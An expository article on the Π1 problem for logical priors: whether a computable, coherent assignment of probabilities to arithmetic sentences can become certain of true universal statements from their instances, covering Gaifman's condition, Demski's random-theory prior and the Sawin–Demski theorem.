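# Learning universal mathematical statements from their instances: the Π1 problem for logical priors

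## What is the problem of learning a universal statement from its instances?

A Π1 ("pi-one") statement says that every natural number has some property that a computer can check number by number. The Π1 problem asks whether a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences can come to assign high probability to true Π1 statements by checking cases, and what drawbacks must come with that ability. It belongs to the study of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts and rules when one hasn't had time to work it out. The logician Haim Gaifman laid much of the groundwork in 1964. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the central theorem in 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California. Two MIRI researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, cited the problem in a 2015 report on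 the field's open questions.

Goldbach's conjecture is a universal statement with many confirmed cases and no proof. It states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. Christian Goldbach proposed a version of it in a 1742 letter to Leonhard Euler. Tomás Oliveira e Silva's computing project has checked every even number up to at least 4×10^18 and found no exception. The project reached that limit in April 2012 and double-checked the first tenth of the range, according to its log, *Goldbach conjecture verification*. Most number theorists believe the statement, but *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 4 December 2026) still treated it as a conjecture.

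George Pólya's conjecture of 1919 also holds for a long run of cases, more than 900 million, before it fails. Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition (so 12 = 2×2×3 has three). Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, without identifying a specific counterexample, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found the smallest one, n = 906,150,257.

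Some patterns hold for much longer before failing. The logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates the number of primes up to x. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page, the estimate has never fallen below the true count up to 10^19, but mathematicians have proved that it does so near 1.4×10^316. That number is too large for any computer to reach by counting primes.

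### Π1, Σ1 and Π2 sentences

A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, φ(n)", where a computation that always ends can check φ(n). An instance is φ(n) for one particular n. Goldbach's conjecture is Π1 because a program can try every pair of primes that might add up to a given even number. The Riemann hypothesis is also Π1, though less obviously, since it concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers: for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and volunteers in the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it with the proof checker Lean a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

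A Σ1 ("sigma-one") sentence has the form "there is an n with φ(n)", where φ is again checkable. "There is an n at which Pólya's conjecture fails" is a true Σ1 sentence, and 906,150,257 is a witness for it. The negation of a Π1 sentence is a Σ1 sentence, since denying that every number has a property means saying that some number lacks it.

A Π2 sentence has one more quantifier than a Π1 sentence. It has the form "for every x there is a y with ψ(x, y)", where a computer can check ψ for any given x and y. P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no quick method of solution, takes this form. It says that for every program x that runs within a polynomial time limit, there is a logical formula y for which x gives the wrong answer when asked whether any assignment of truth values satisfies y. Given x and y, a computer can run the program and compare its answer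 with an exhaustive search. P ≠ NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had just proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that mathematicians have regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Instances of a Π2 sentence are harder to use as evidence than instances of a Π1 sentence. For a given x, a search may find a suitable y, but if none exists the search never ends, so failing to find one after a year does not refute the sentence.

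These classes differ greatly in provability. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, proves every true Σ1 sentence. Given a witness, one can write out the computation that verifies φ for it, turn each step into a line of formal proof, and conclude that there is an n with φ(n). A refutation of Pólya's conjecture written this way would be extremely long but finite.

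The same method applied to a true Π1 sentence proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, one at a time, but no finite proof can contain them all. A general argument may cover every number at once, but PA may not have one. The standard example is "PA is consistent", which as a Π1 sentence means that no number n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. A computer can check any particular n, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove the whole sentence unless PA is inconsistent.

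PA can refute any false Π1 sentence, because the sentence has a counterexample that PA can verify. But PA may never prove a true one, even as more and more of its instances are confirmed. Someone who believed only what PA proves would never accept such an unproved sentence, however many instances they had checked.

### Knowing the machine but not the output

Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 report, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, introduces logical uncertainty with the example of a black box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine. A ball enters the box through one chute and leaves through one of two others. A person who does not know which machine is inside has ordinary uncertainty, which the report calls environmental. A person who has the full plans may still be logically uncertain about where the ball will come out, because tracing its path would take too long.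 Standard probability theory cannot represent this second kind of uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what they believe.

The abstract, which MIRI's *New report* post reprints, uses software instead of the machine: one can know a programming language and a program "without knowing what the program outputs". In an online discussion of the report, Soares gave the example of a short program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with fewer than a googol (10^100) symbols. In 2015, anyone who could read the code would have understood it completely, but nobody knew what it would print. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines, far below the limit, so a program that searched in Lean's formal system would eventually report success. People learned this by further reasoning alone.

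### Probabilities as weights on completions

Most work on logical uncertainty begins with an ideal that no actual reasoner can meet. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it gives 1 to every theorem of PA and adds up over sentences that exclude each other. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, puts the requirement as three rules. A trivially true sentence gets probability 1; equivalent sentences get the same probability; and for any two sentences,

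P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

If φ is trivially true, the last rule becomes P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. Coherence is a strong requirement. PA settles every digit of π, so a coherent assignment gives probability 0 or 1 to any claim about the 10^100th digit, whereas a sensible person would give each possible value probability 1/10.

Gaifman's 1964 result describes all coherent assignments. A completion is a consistent theory that contains PA and, for each sentence, either the sentence or its negation. If we distribute a total weight of 1 over the completions and let P(φ) be the combined weight of those that contain φ, then P is coherent. This is because every completion contains all of PA's theorems, and every completion that contains φ contains exactly one of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ".

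Conversely, every coherent assignment comes from a weighting of this kind. If we list all the sentences in order, the first divides the total weight of 1 into a part for the sentence and a part for its negation. The second divides each of those parts again, and so on, and the addition rule ensures that the pieces always sum to the part that was divided. A path that follows this branching forever, always through pieces of positive weight, never meets a contradiction and settles every sentence, so it is a completion. The sizes of the pieces determine the weighting. For this reason, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions* treats choosing a completion at random and choosing coherent probabilities as the same task.

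One completion of PA consists of all the true sentences of arithmetic. Others contain falsehoods that PA cannot refute. For example, PA does not prove "PA is consistent", so some completions include the negation of that sentence. Such a completion contains the sentence "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1" and also, for each particular number, the sentence that it does not encode one. The universal sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1" therefore fails in that completion, although all its instances hold. Weight on completions like these can keep a true Π1 sentence below probability 1 even after every instance has been verified, and the Gaifman condition rules out such weight. Yuan notes that somebody who starts from PA and then becomes convinced that PA is consistent will drop the completions containing the negation by ordinary conditioning. Because PA does not prove its own consistency,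 that conviction has to come from outside PA.

No program can compute a coherent assignment. A program that could calculate P(φ) to within 1/4 could also sort all sentences into two sets, one containing every theorem and the other every refutable sentence, and logicians know that no program can do this. The usual fallback is to require only that P be approximable, which means that some program outputs guesses M_1(φ), M_2(φ), M_3(φ), … that converge to P(φ) for every sentence φ. The program doesn't have to output how close each guess is to P(φ).

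A logical prior assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language before anyone works out which are true. If the prior is coherent, it already gives probability 1 to every true instance of a Π1 sentence, because Peano arithmetic (PA) proves each of them. Checking more instances therefore doesn't change the prior, only the guesses of the program doing the checking.

### Which properties can a prior have together?

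MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), includes a problem called "Logical Priors". The problem is to identify satisfactory priors over sentences that a reasoner with limited resources can approximate. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody yet knows which properties a prior should have, or which it can have. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive prior, intended partly to allow universal hypotheses to be confirmed, but Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate it. Demski and Paul Christiano had each proposed another prior, but Soares and Fallenstein consider neither fully satisfactory.

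The 2015 report split the question into separate desiderata. Eisenstat (2015), in *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, counted eight and proposed working out which priors satisfy which ones. The Π1 problem is to work out which of them a prior can satisfy together with one in particular, belief in true universal sentences.

That property has intuitive appeal. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), the post that released Sawin and Demski's paper, begins with the idea that an agent who sees unboundedly many examples of a true Π1 statement should, it seems, grow more and more confident in it, "converging toward probability 1". In a reply to Yuan, the philosopher David Corfield calculated how much a single check should raise confidence. Suppose you have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you give it a 50% chance of being right. You then notice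 that it yields the correct area for a flat ring, which is a special case. If you had given a 10% chance to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Further checks can raise it more.

Consider a program that gives a Π1 sentence probability 1 − 1/n after n successful checks and drops to 0 as soon as it finds a counterexample. It will give Pólya's conjecture too high a probability for about 900 million steps, then give it 0 from then on. In the limit it is right about every Π1 sentence, including those that PA cannot prove. Converging to the truth is therefore easy for Π1 sentences taken by themselves. It is harder when the same program must also give coherent probabilities to all other sentences. Sawin and Demski proved that, under some plausible further conditions, such a program will disbelieve true Π2 sentences.

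Some philosophers doubt that instances deserve this much trust in arithmetic. Alan Baker, in "Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?" (2007), objected that every number anyone has checked is tiny. The numbers checked for Goldbach's conjecture all come from the beginning of an infinite sequence, and size matters here because primes become rarer as numbers grow. Alexander Paseau, in "Arithmetic, Enumerative Induction and Size Bias" (2021), distinguished several versions of this scepticism and raised difficulties for all of them.

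Mathematical practice gives the sceptics some support. Confidence in Goldbach's conjecture rests on more than the number of cases checked. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to grow as the even number gets larger, so exceptions look less likely among larger numbers. For example, 10 has two ways, 100 has six and 1,000 has twenty-eight. Pólya's conjecture had also held in every case checked when Albert Ingham gave theoretical reasons to doubt it in 1942.

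Still, size bias seems a better argument against quick confidence than against confidence in the limit. If a universal statement is false, it has a first counterexample. If a person assigns each number a probability of being that counterexample, the probabilities sum to at most 1, so the total for numbers beyond n must shrink towards 0 as n grows. It may shrink extremely slowly, and the example of li(x) suggests that it should.

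A reader of the 2015 report raised a different doubt in the online discussion, about whether limits are a fair test of a prior. A working reasoner's probabilities change as it spends more computing time, so the reader thought one should examine the entire algorithm and not an idealised prior that the algorithm never reaches. Soares agreed about the algorithm. He regarded the desiderata as a "litmus test" for whether an idea is worth pursuing, and he expected researchers to develop the prior and its approximation together. That use seems reasonable, because if a prior leaves a true Π1 sentence at one half, no amount of extra computing will make the algorithm's guesses settle near 1. But passing the test means little, since even when the prior gives the sentence probability 1, the guesses may still be poor at every stage that anyone has time to compute.

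## When do confirmed instances make a universal statement certain?

The answer is simplest for a property that the axioms of arithmetic do not settle. Suppose there are infinitely many ravens, numbered 0, 1, 2, and so on. We add a symbol for blackness to the language of PA and let φ(n) mean that raven n is black. PA does not determine which ravens are black, so a coherent prior P can give φ(0) any probability, and observing a black raven can raise or lower the probability of other sentences.

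Write U for "for every n, φ(n)" and C_n for "φ(0) and … and φ(n)". Since U implies C_n, P(U) can't exceed P(C_n). Each additional raven makes C_n a stronger claim, so P(C_n) can only fall or stay level as n grows. It approaches a limit, which is at least P(U). The Gaifman condition requires the two to be equal:

P(U) = lim P(C_n) as n → ∞.

The probability that all ravens are black is the limit, as n goes to infinity, of the probability that the first n ravens are black. Gaifman introduced a condition of this form in the 1960s, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss later named it after him, according to *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982).

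The learning result follows in two lines. By the definition of conditional probability, P(U | C_n) = P(U and C_n)/P(C_n). Because U implies C_n, the numerator is just P(U), which gives

P(U | C_n) = P(U)/P(C_n).

If P(U) is positive and the Gaifman condition holds, P(C_n) falls towards P(U), so belief in U, which is P(U)/P(C_n), tends to 1. For example, suppose P(U) is 0.20. When P(C_n) has fallen to 0.40, belief in U is 0.5, and when P(C_n) reaches 0.21, belief is above 0.95. How many ravens this takes depends on how much probability the prior puts on a first exception very far down the list.

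### A ceiling on belief

If P(U) is still 0.20 but the Gaifman condition doesn't hold, P(C_n) might fall only as far as 0.25. Belief in U could then never rise above 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, however many black ravens are observed.

Completions that contain U have a total weight of 0.20, and completions in which some particular raven, such as number 7 or number 10^50, is not black have a total weight of 0.75. Observing black ravens gradually rules out the second group. The remaining 0.05 belongs to completions that contain every ordinary instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), and so on, but also contain "some raven is not black". No observation of a raven with an ordinary number can rule these out, so U never becomes certain. The Gaifman condition amounts to giving completions of this kind no weight.

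Such completions are consistent because a proof uses only finitely many sentences. Any finite set of black ravens is compatible with a non-black one somewhere else, so no proof can derive a contradiction from the whole list. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* gives a model of arithmetic without addition or multiplication. The model contains the ordinary numbers and a separate chain of "non-standard" numbers with no beginning or end. The property holds for every number except one non-standard number. A prior that puts all its weight on this model gives every ordinary instance probability 1 and the universal statement probability 0.

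The learning result also needs P(U) to be positive, and a prior that looks harmless can violate this. Hutter and colleagues consider a prior that makes all colour combinations for the first n ravens equally likely, with probability 2^−n each. The earlier ravens then carry no information about the next one, so after n black ravens, the next still has a probability of 1/2 of being black. The probability that all ravens are black is at most 2^−m for every m, so it is 0. Observing black ravens can't raise it, so even after a million of them, this prior gives probability 1 to the existence of a raven that isn't black.

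Giving U some weight of its own fixes this. If half the weight goes on "all ravens are black" and half on the equal-chances prior, then after ten black ravens the probability of U is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 2^−10), or about 99.9%.

### Priors that can confirm every universal hypothesis

Hutter and his co-authors, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther, wanted one prior that would do this for all universal hypotheses at once. They wanted its probabilities to agree with what a reasoner already knows, allow consistent inference, and reduce to ordinary deduction when every probability is 0 or 1. The probabilities should also support Bayesian learning from evidence, reach the truth in the limit, and let instances confirm universal statements. They proved that priors with all these features exist.

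To secure the positive starting probability, they drew on the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. Anything that can happen should therefore have a probability above zero. Their strong Cournot condition applies this to every satisfiable sentence, meaning one that is true in some model. They wanted this because Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero.

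The strong Cournot condition conflicts with the Gaifman condition. In a language with one name, a, and one property, p, the sentence "a has p, but something lacks p" is satisfiable, since a second, unnamed object could lack p. The Gaifman condition makes "everything has p" as probable as "a has p", because a is the only name. So "a has p, but something lacks p" gets probability 0, but the strong Cournot condition requires its probability to be positive. The negation of "PA is consistent" leads to the same conflict in arithmetic.

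Hutter and colleagues therefore use the weaker, plain Cournot condition, which requires positive probability only for sentences that are true in some separating model. In a separating model, any two different functions that the language can name differ for some argument that it can also name. So a universal statement that is false in such a model has a counterexample that the language can name.

A prior can meet both the plain Cournot condition and the Gaifman condition. The proof constructs one from a list of all the sentences that have a separating model, with one such model chosen for each sentence. The i-th model gets weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first gets 1/2, the second 1/6, and the third 1/12. These weights add up to 1. Every sentence on the list has positive probability because its chosen model has positive weight. The Gaifman condition holds because models with nameless exceptions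 get no weight.

Their theorem on learning says that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if it meets both conditions. Any prior that learns in this way must therefore satisfy the Gaifman condition. But a computer can't carry out the construction, because no program can decide which sentences have separating models.

The result also depends on what can be named in the language. If the language allows phrases like the English "the one number that lacks the property", such a phrase can name the non-standard exception in the model described above, and the exception becomes one of the cases that the Gaifman condition covers. Checking 0, 1, 2 and so on then never reaches all the cases, so the learning result for ordinary numbers no longer holds. Hutter and colleagues found no way to avoid this and left such phrases out of their logic.

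They also discuss the objection that experience is always finite, so a condition about infinite limits has no practical importance. They reply that results about limits are usually easier to get first and sharpen later, and that such results help in finding good priors for finite evidence. The ceiling example partly supports this reply. If a prior's confidence in the universal statement can't rise above 0.8, no finite number of ravens will bring it to 90%. But a prior that meets the Gaifman condition may stay just as low for the first 10^100 ravens, so the condition alone doesn't guarantee high confidence within a human lifetime.

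### Instances mixed with other evidence

The learning result assumes that a person conditions only on the instances. Real evidence usually includes other facts, which can prevent convergence even when they agree with the hypothesis.

One example is a prior over endless sequences of bits, numbered from 0. It puts half its weight on the theory that the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses, and half on the reverse theory, that the odd-numbered bits are all 0 and the even-numbered bits are fair coin tosses. The hypothesis "all even-numbered bits are 0" starts at probability 1/2, since the first theory implies it and the second gives it probability 0.

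Suppose someone looks only at even-numbered bits and finds k zeros. The first theory assigns these zeros probability 1 and the second assigns them probability 2^−k, so the hypothesis now has probability 1/(1 + 2^−k). As the learning result implies, this tends to 1 as k grows.

Suppose the person looks at every bit in order and they are all 0. Bit 0 favours the first theory by a factor of 2, so the probability of the hypothesis rises to 2/3. Bit 1 favours the second theory by the same factor, so the probability drops back to 1/2. Bit 2 raises it to 2/3 again, and it alternates between these two values forever, although every even-numbered bit confirms the hypothesis.

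This doesn't contradict the learning result, because the person is no longer conditioning on the instances alone. Each odd-numbered zero is evidence for the rival theory and cancels the effect of the zero before it. Gaifman and Snir proved a theorem that covers mixed evidence. If the evidence eventually distinguishes any two possible worlds, the probability of every hypothesis converges to 1 where it is true and to 0 where it is false. This holds "almost everywhere", meaning in a set of worlds to which the prior gives probability 1. The all-zero sequence has probability 0 under both theories, so it can be one of the exceptions.

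Gaifman and Snir call guarantees like this and the law of large numbers "inner answers", because the prior itself determines which worlds are negligible. Someone who thinks every bit might be 0 should use a different prior. Moving 1% of the weight to "every bit is 0" is enough to stop the probability from swinging. After twenty zeros, the hypothesis about even-numbered bits has a probability of about 96%, which converges to 1 as the zeros continue. A prior that meets the plain Cournot condition automatically gives "every bit is 0" some weight, as long as the language can express it.

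### From ravens to arithmetic

If every instance of a Π1 sentence of pure arithmetic, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is true, a coherent prior already gives each C_n probability 1. Conditioning on C_n then changes nothing, because P(U | C_n) = P(U)/P(C_n) = P(U). Only the guesses of a program that approximates the prior can improve as it checks instances.

The Gaifman condition still has a strong effect. If every C_n has probability 1, their limit is 1, so P(U) must be 1. Applied to all sentences of arithmetic, the condition fixes every probability, one level of quantifiers at a time:

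1. PA proves every true checkable sentence and refutes every false one, so these have probability 1 and 0.
2. A true Π1 sentence has only true checkable instances. Each has probability 1, so each finite conjunction does too, and the Gaifman condition gives the sentence probability 1. A false Π1 sentence has a false instance with probability 0, so its own probability is 0.
3. Every Σ1 sentence is equivalent to the negation of a Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1 if true and 0 if false.
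4. The instances of a Π2 sentence, "for every x there is a y with ψ(x, y)", are Σ1 sentences, whose probabilities step 3 has fixed. The argument of step 2 then works again. If all the instances are true, the Π2 sentence has probability 1, and if one is false it has probability 0.
5. Negation extends this to Σ2 sentences, which serve as instances for the next level, and so on. Logicians can rewrite any sentence of arithmetic with a finite number of alternating quantifiers at the front, so this procedure reaches all of them.

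The only coherent prior for pure arithmetic that fully satisfies the Gaifman condition is the one that assigns probability 1 to every true sentence.

A theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski implies that no program can approximate that prior. Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. For any formula T, Gödel's methods produce a sentence equivalent to "T does not hold of this sentence". If T held of exactly the true sentences, that sentence would be true if and only if it was not true.

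A program that approximated truth in this way would give us a formula defining arithmetical truth, which cannot exist. Suppose its guesses M_n(φ) converge to 1 for every true φ and to 0 for every false one. Then φ is true exactly when there is a stage m such that M_n(φ) is above 1/2 for every n from m onwards. The language of arithmetic can describe any program and its outputs, so it can express this condition as a formula that defines truth. More computing time doesn't help, since the argument already allows the program to run forever.

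Gaifman and Snir made the same observation about their own probabilities, which give every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1. They still found a use for such functions by measuring how hard it is to define their values for simple observations, since those values determine all the others. For example, a fair-coin prior is easy to compute for any finite list of tosses, even though no formula of arithmetic defines its values for all sentences.

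*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists seventeen desirable features of reasoning under logical uncertainty and notes that three of them can't hold together: computable approximation, coherence in the limit, and growing certainty about universal statements from their instances. A designer who wants an approximable prior must therefore give up at least one of the other two. The paper states the third feature only for Π1 sentences, which is a weaker requirement, and the argument from Tarski's theorem doesn't settle whether this weaker version is compatible with the other two features.

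### Demski's random theories

The prior in *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) is coherent and approximable, but it does not guarantee that confirmed instances make a universal statement certain. Demski builds a theory by drawing sentences at random. A simple random grammar generates each sentence symbol by symbol, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. The process keeps each new sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, discards it otherwise, and continues forever. A sentence's probability is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. To get a prior for arithmetic, one can start from PA's axioms.

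The result is coherent. Every theorem eventually comes up, and the process accepts it because a theorem never contradicts the sentences already kept. For any other sentence, the process eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation, but never both. In the limit, each run therefore produces a completion.

No program can carry out the process exactly, so Demski approximates it in rounds. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, the program draws sentences one at a time and adds them to a list. After each draw, it spends a limited time looking for a contradiction and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. The round ends when the list includes A or its negation, and the program records which. The time limit rises with each round. Any contradiction can be found by a finite search, so undetected contradictions become rarer, and the proportion of rounds that end with A converges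 to A's probability.

Now let A be "PA is consistent". Since PA can't prove A, the process has a positive chance of drawing A's negation first, after which it must reject A. The probability of A is therefore below 1. If no other sentence affected the outcome, and A came up twice as often as its negation, A would have probability 2/3. The remaining 1/3 would go to completions like those that received the 0.05 in the ravens example.

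Demski concedes that the probability of a universal statement doesn't go to 1 as its instances accumulate. He remarks that this fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases. He still expects some learning in the approximations, where the probability should tend to rise as the program verifies more instances, although he couldn't make this precise without further assumptions. The method suggests how the probability would rise. A list that includes "φ fails at 1,000" can survive an early round in which the program has no time to check φ(1,000). Later rounds find the contradiction, so fewer of them end with the universal statement rejected. But a list that includes only "φ fails somewhere" survives every round if PA can't refute it, and these lists keep the estimate from reaching 1.

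Benya Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague later modified the process to sample Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs, instead of single sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes this version. The change doesn't remove the ceiling, because a machine that prints the negation of "PA is consistent" may still be sampled first.

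## Can beliefs refined by a computer converge on every true universal statement?

The full Gaifman condition is too strong for arithmetic, because no program can approximate a prior that meets it. A natural weaker condition requires certainty only about true Π1 sentences. Demski's random-theory prior does not meet this condition either, and participants at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 spent about a day reviewing it and looking for improvements.

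They had reasons to want the weaker property. For any axioms that a program can list, "these axioms are consistent" is a Π1 sentence, so the prior would be certain of the consistency of every consistent system of this kind, including PA. It would also assign probability 1 to many truths about its own values. Take the claim that from some stage onwards the guesses for φ stay above 0.6. If this is true, there is a particular stage n from which they stay above 0.6, and the claim that they do so from stage n onwards is Π1. The prior gives that Π1 claim probability 1, so it must also give probability 1 to the general claim, which follows from it.

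Will Sawin, then at Princeton, proved at the workshop that the property has a serious drawback, and he and Demski wrote up the result in a report that MIRI released in December 2014. According to the abstract of "Computable probability distributions which converge...", the assumption about Π1 sentences, together with "some plausible coherence properties", implies that some short true Π2 statements get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. In a sharper version that circulated online, a coherent, approximable prior that gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1 must give some true Π2 sentence probability 0.

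### From certainty about Π1 to disbelief in Π2

Let P be an approximable prior with guesses M_n, and suppose that P gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. The sharper version follows from two coherence rules: P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), and "there is an x with φ(x)" is at least as probable as φ(x) for any particular x.

1. A true Σ2 sentence, "there is an x such that for every y, ψ(x, y)", has a witness. The claim about the witness is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1, and by the second rule the Σ2 sentence has probability 1 too.
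2. The negation of a false Π2 sentence is a true Σ2 sentence. By step 1 and the first rule, every false Π2 sentence has probability 0.
3. P(φ) is positive exactly when there is an N such that M_n(φ) ≥ 1/N for every n ≥ N. If P(φ) is 0.1, for example, the guesses eventually stay above 0.05, and any N that is at least 20 and past that point will do. Conversely, guesses that stay at or above 1/N can't converge to 0. The condition has the Σ2 form, because a computer can check each guess.
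4. Suppose every true Π2 sentence had positive probability. Since the false ones have probability 0, a Π2 sentence would be true exactly when it met the condition in step 3, and a Σ2 formula would define truth for Π2 sentences. The arithmetical hierarchy theorem, which goes back to Stephen Kleene in the 1940s, rules this out. So some true Π2 sentence has probability 0.

One can write down such a sentence explicitly. Gödel's methods produce a Π2 sentence D that is equivalent to

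for every N, there is an n ≥ N with M_n(D) < 1/N.

By step 3, this is equivalent to saying that P(D) is not positive. If D were false, P(D) would be positive, but false Π2 sentences have probability 0. So D is true, and P(D) is 0. D contains only the guessing program's code and some fixed machinery, which fits the word "short" in the abstract.

Every instance of D is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. A prior that gives theorems probability 1 would therefore give probability 1 to each instance of D but probability 0 to D itself. This is the largest possible failure of the Gaifman condition, and it occurs one level above the Π1 sentences. The prior also falls short of the hoped-for self-knowledge, since it gives probability 1 to the false statement that its guesses for D stay above some positive level.

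A probability of 0 is much worse than a low one because conditioning on evidence can never raise it. For this reason, Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatism to assign 0 to a consistent sentence. We use probabilities for unsettled mathematics to express degrees of belief between acceptance and rejection, but P assigns D no such intermediate probability.

D is an artificial sentence, but P must also give probability 0 to infinitely many other true Π2 sentences. If there were only finitely many, one could list them and change the condition in step 3 to "P(φ) is positive or φ is on the list", which would again define Π2 truth with a Σ2 formula. The proof does not show that any sentence of independent interest, such as P ≠ NP, is among the true sentences given probability 0.

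Assignments that obey only the two rules exist, at least for sentences written with all their quantifiers at the front. A program can handle one-quantifier sentences as the earlier program did, giving a Π1 sentence probability 1 − 1/n after n successful checks. It can then give every Σ2 sentence probability 1, every Π2 sentence probability 0, and every more complex sentence probability 1/2. This is absurd, because it gives probability 0 to Euclid's theorem that for every N there is a prime larger than N, a Π2 sentence that PA proves. The two rules are clearly only a small part of coherence.

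### Full coherence rules the prior out

If P must obey all the rules of coherence, not just those two, then no approximable prior can give every true Π1 sentence probability 1. The sharper version of the theorem is still correct, but no prior meets its conditions.

The argument adapts a device that the logician J. Barkley Rosser used in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The guesses for a sentence are called low from stage N if they are below 2/3 from that stage on, and high from stage N if they are above 1/3 from that stage on. Convergent guesses are eventually low, high or both, because any limit is below 2/3 or above 1/3. Guesses that settle at 1/2, for example, are eventually both.

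Let G be a sentence equivalent to "there is an N such that the guesses for G are low from stage N and are not high from any earlier stage". The guesses are low from stage N if M_n(G) < 2/3 for every n ≥ N. They are not high from any earlier stage if, for every N′ < N, there is an n ≥ N′ with M_n(G) ≤ 1/3.

Suppose G is true, and take an N that makes it true. The statement that the guesses are low from stage N onward is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. The second part consists of finitely many true Σ1 sentences, which PA proves. Together, the two parts imply G, so P(G) = 1. But the guesses for G stay below 2/3 from stage N onward, so they can't converge to 1.

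Suppose instead that G is false. Then the guesses must be high from some stage. If there is no stage from which they are low, they are eventually high because they converge. If there is such a stage, they were high from an earlier one because G is false. Let K be the first stage from which the guesses are high.

- That the guesses are high from K is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1.
- The guesses are not low from K, since otherwise K would make G true. So some guess at or after K is at least 2/3, and PA proves this by running the program.
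- These two facts refute G. Any N from which the guesses are low has to come after K, and the guesses are already high from K, which is an earlier stage.

So P(G) = 0. But the guesses for G stay above 1/3 from stage K onward, so they can't converge to 0. Both cases are impossible, so no such prior exists.

This confirms the three-way conflict that Garrabrant and colleagues reported, and restricting certainty to Π1 sentences doesn't avoid it.

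The argument also shows that every coherent, approximable prior gives some true Π1 sentence a probability of at most 2/3. Whether G is true or false, the argument relies on a single true Π1 sentence about the guesses for G. Let t be its probability. If G is true, then t ≤ P(G) ≤ 2/3. If G is false, then 1/3 ≤ P(G) ≤ 1 − t. In both cases, t ≤ 2/3.

### No common floor

No coherent, approximable prior can even keep the probability of every true Π1 sentence above some fixed positive level, whether that level is 1% or far lower.

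Suppose every true Π1 sentence had a probability of at least c, and let T_k be the conjunction of the first k true Π1 sentences in some fixed list. T_k is true, and it is equivalent to a single Π1 sentence because one can check all k properties for each number in turn. So P(T_k) is at least c for every k. As k grows, P(T_k) never increases, so it approaches a limit w, which is also at least c. This limit is the total weight of the completions that contain all the true Π1 sentences.

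Conditioning on T_k for a large enough k now leads to a contradiction. If w is 0.01, for example, some k makes P(T_k) less than 0.0125. After conditioning on that T_k, the completions that contain every true Π1 sentence have a weight above 0.01/0.0125 = 0.8, so every true Π1 sentence has a conditional probability above 0.8. The conditional prior is still coherent, and it is still approximable, by the ratio M_n(φ and T_k)/M_n(T_k). But every coherent, approximable prior gives some true Π1 sentence a probability of at most 2/3. The argument only requires that a program with the right T_k written into it exists, even if nobody knows which sentences belong in T_k.

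So the limit w must be 0. For Demski's prior, this means that with probability 1 the random process produces a theory that denies at least one true Π1 sentence.

A floor that depends on sentence length is still possible. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, described properties that participants at another MIRI workshop, in December 2013, wanted from a logical prior. One was that a sentence of length ℓ should have a probability of at least 2^−ℓ unless coherence forces it to 0, so that statements that might turn out to be true would not get negligible probabilities. According to Hahn, Demski's prior meets this condition. The condition is consistent with the argument above because T_k gets longer as k grows, so its floor falls towards 0.

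Garrabrant and colleagues list a related condition, uniform non-dogmatism, which they trace to Demski's 2012 paper. It requires that if a program can list the axioms of a consistent theory, the probabilities of ever longer conjunctions of those axioms stay above some positive number. This too is compatible with w = 0, because no program can list exactly the true Π1 sentences. Such a list, together with PA's proofs of the negations of the false ones, would let a program decide every Π1 sentence.

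### Hutter's prior and the question of priority

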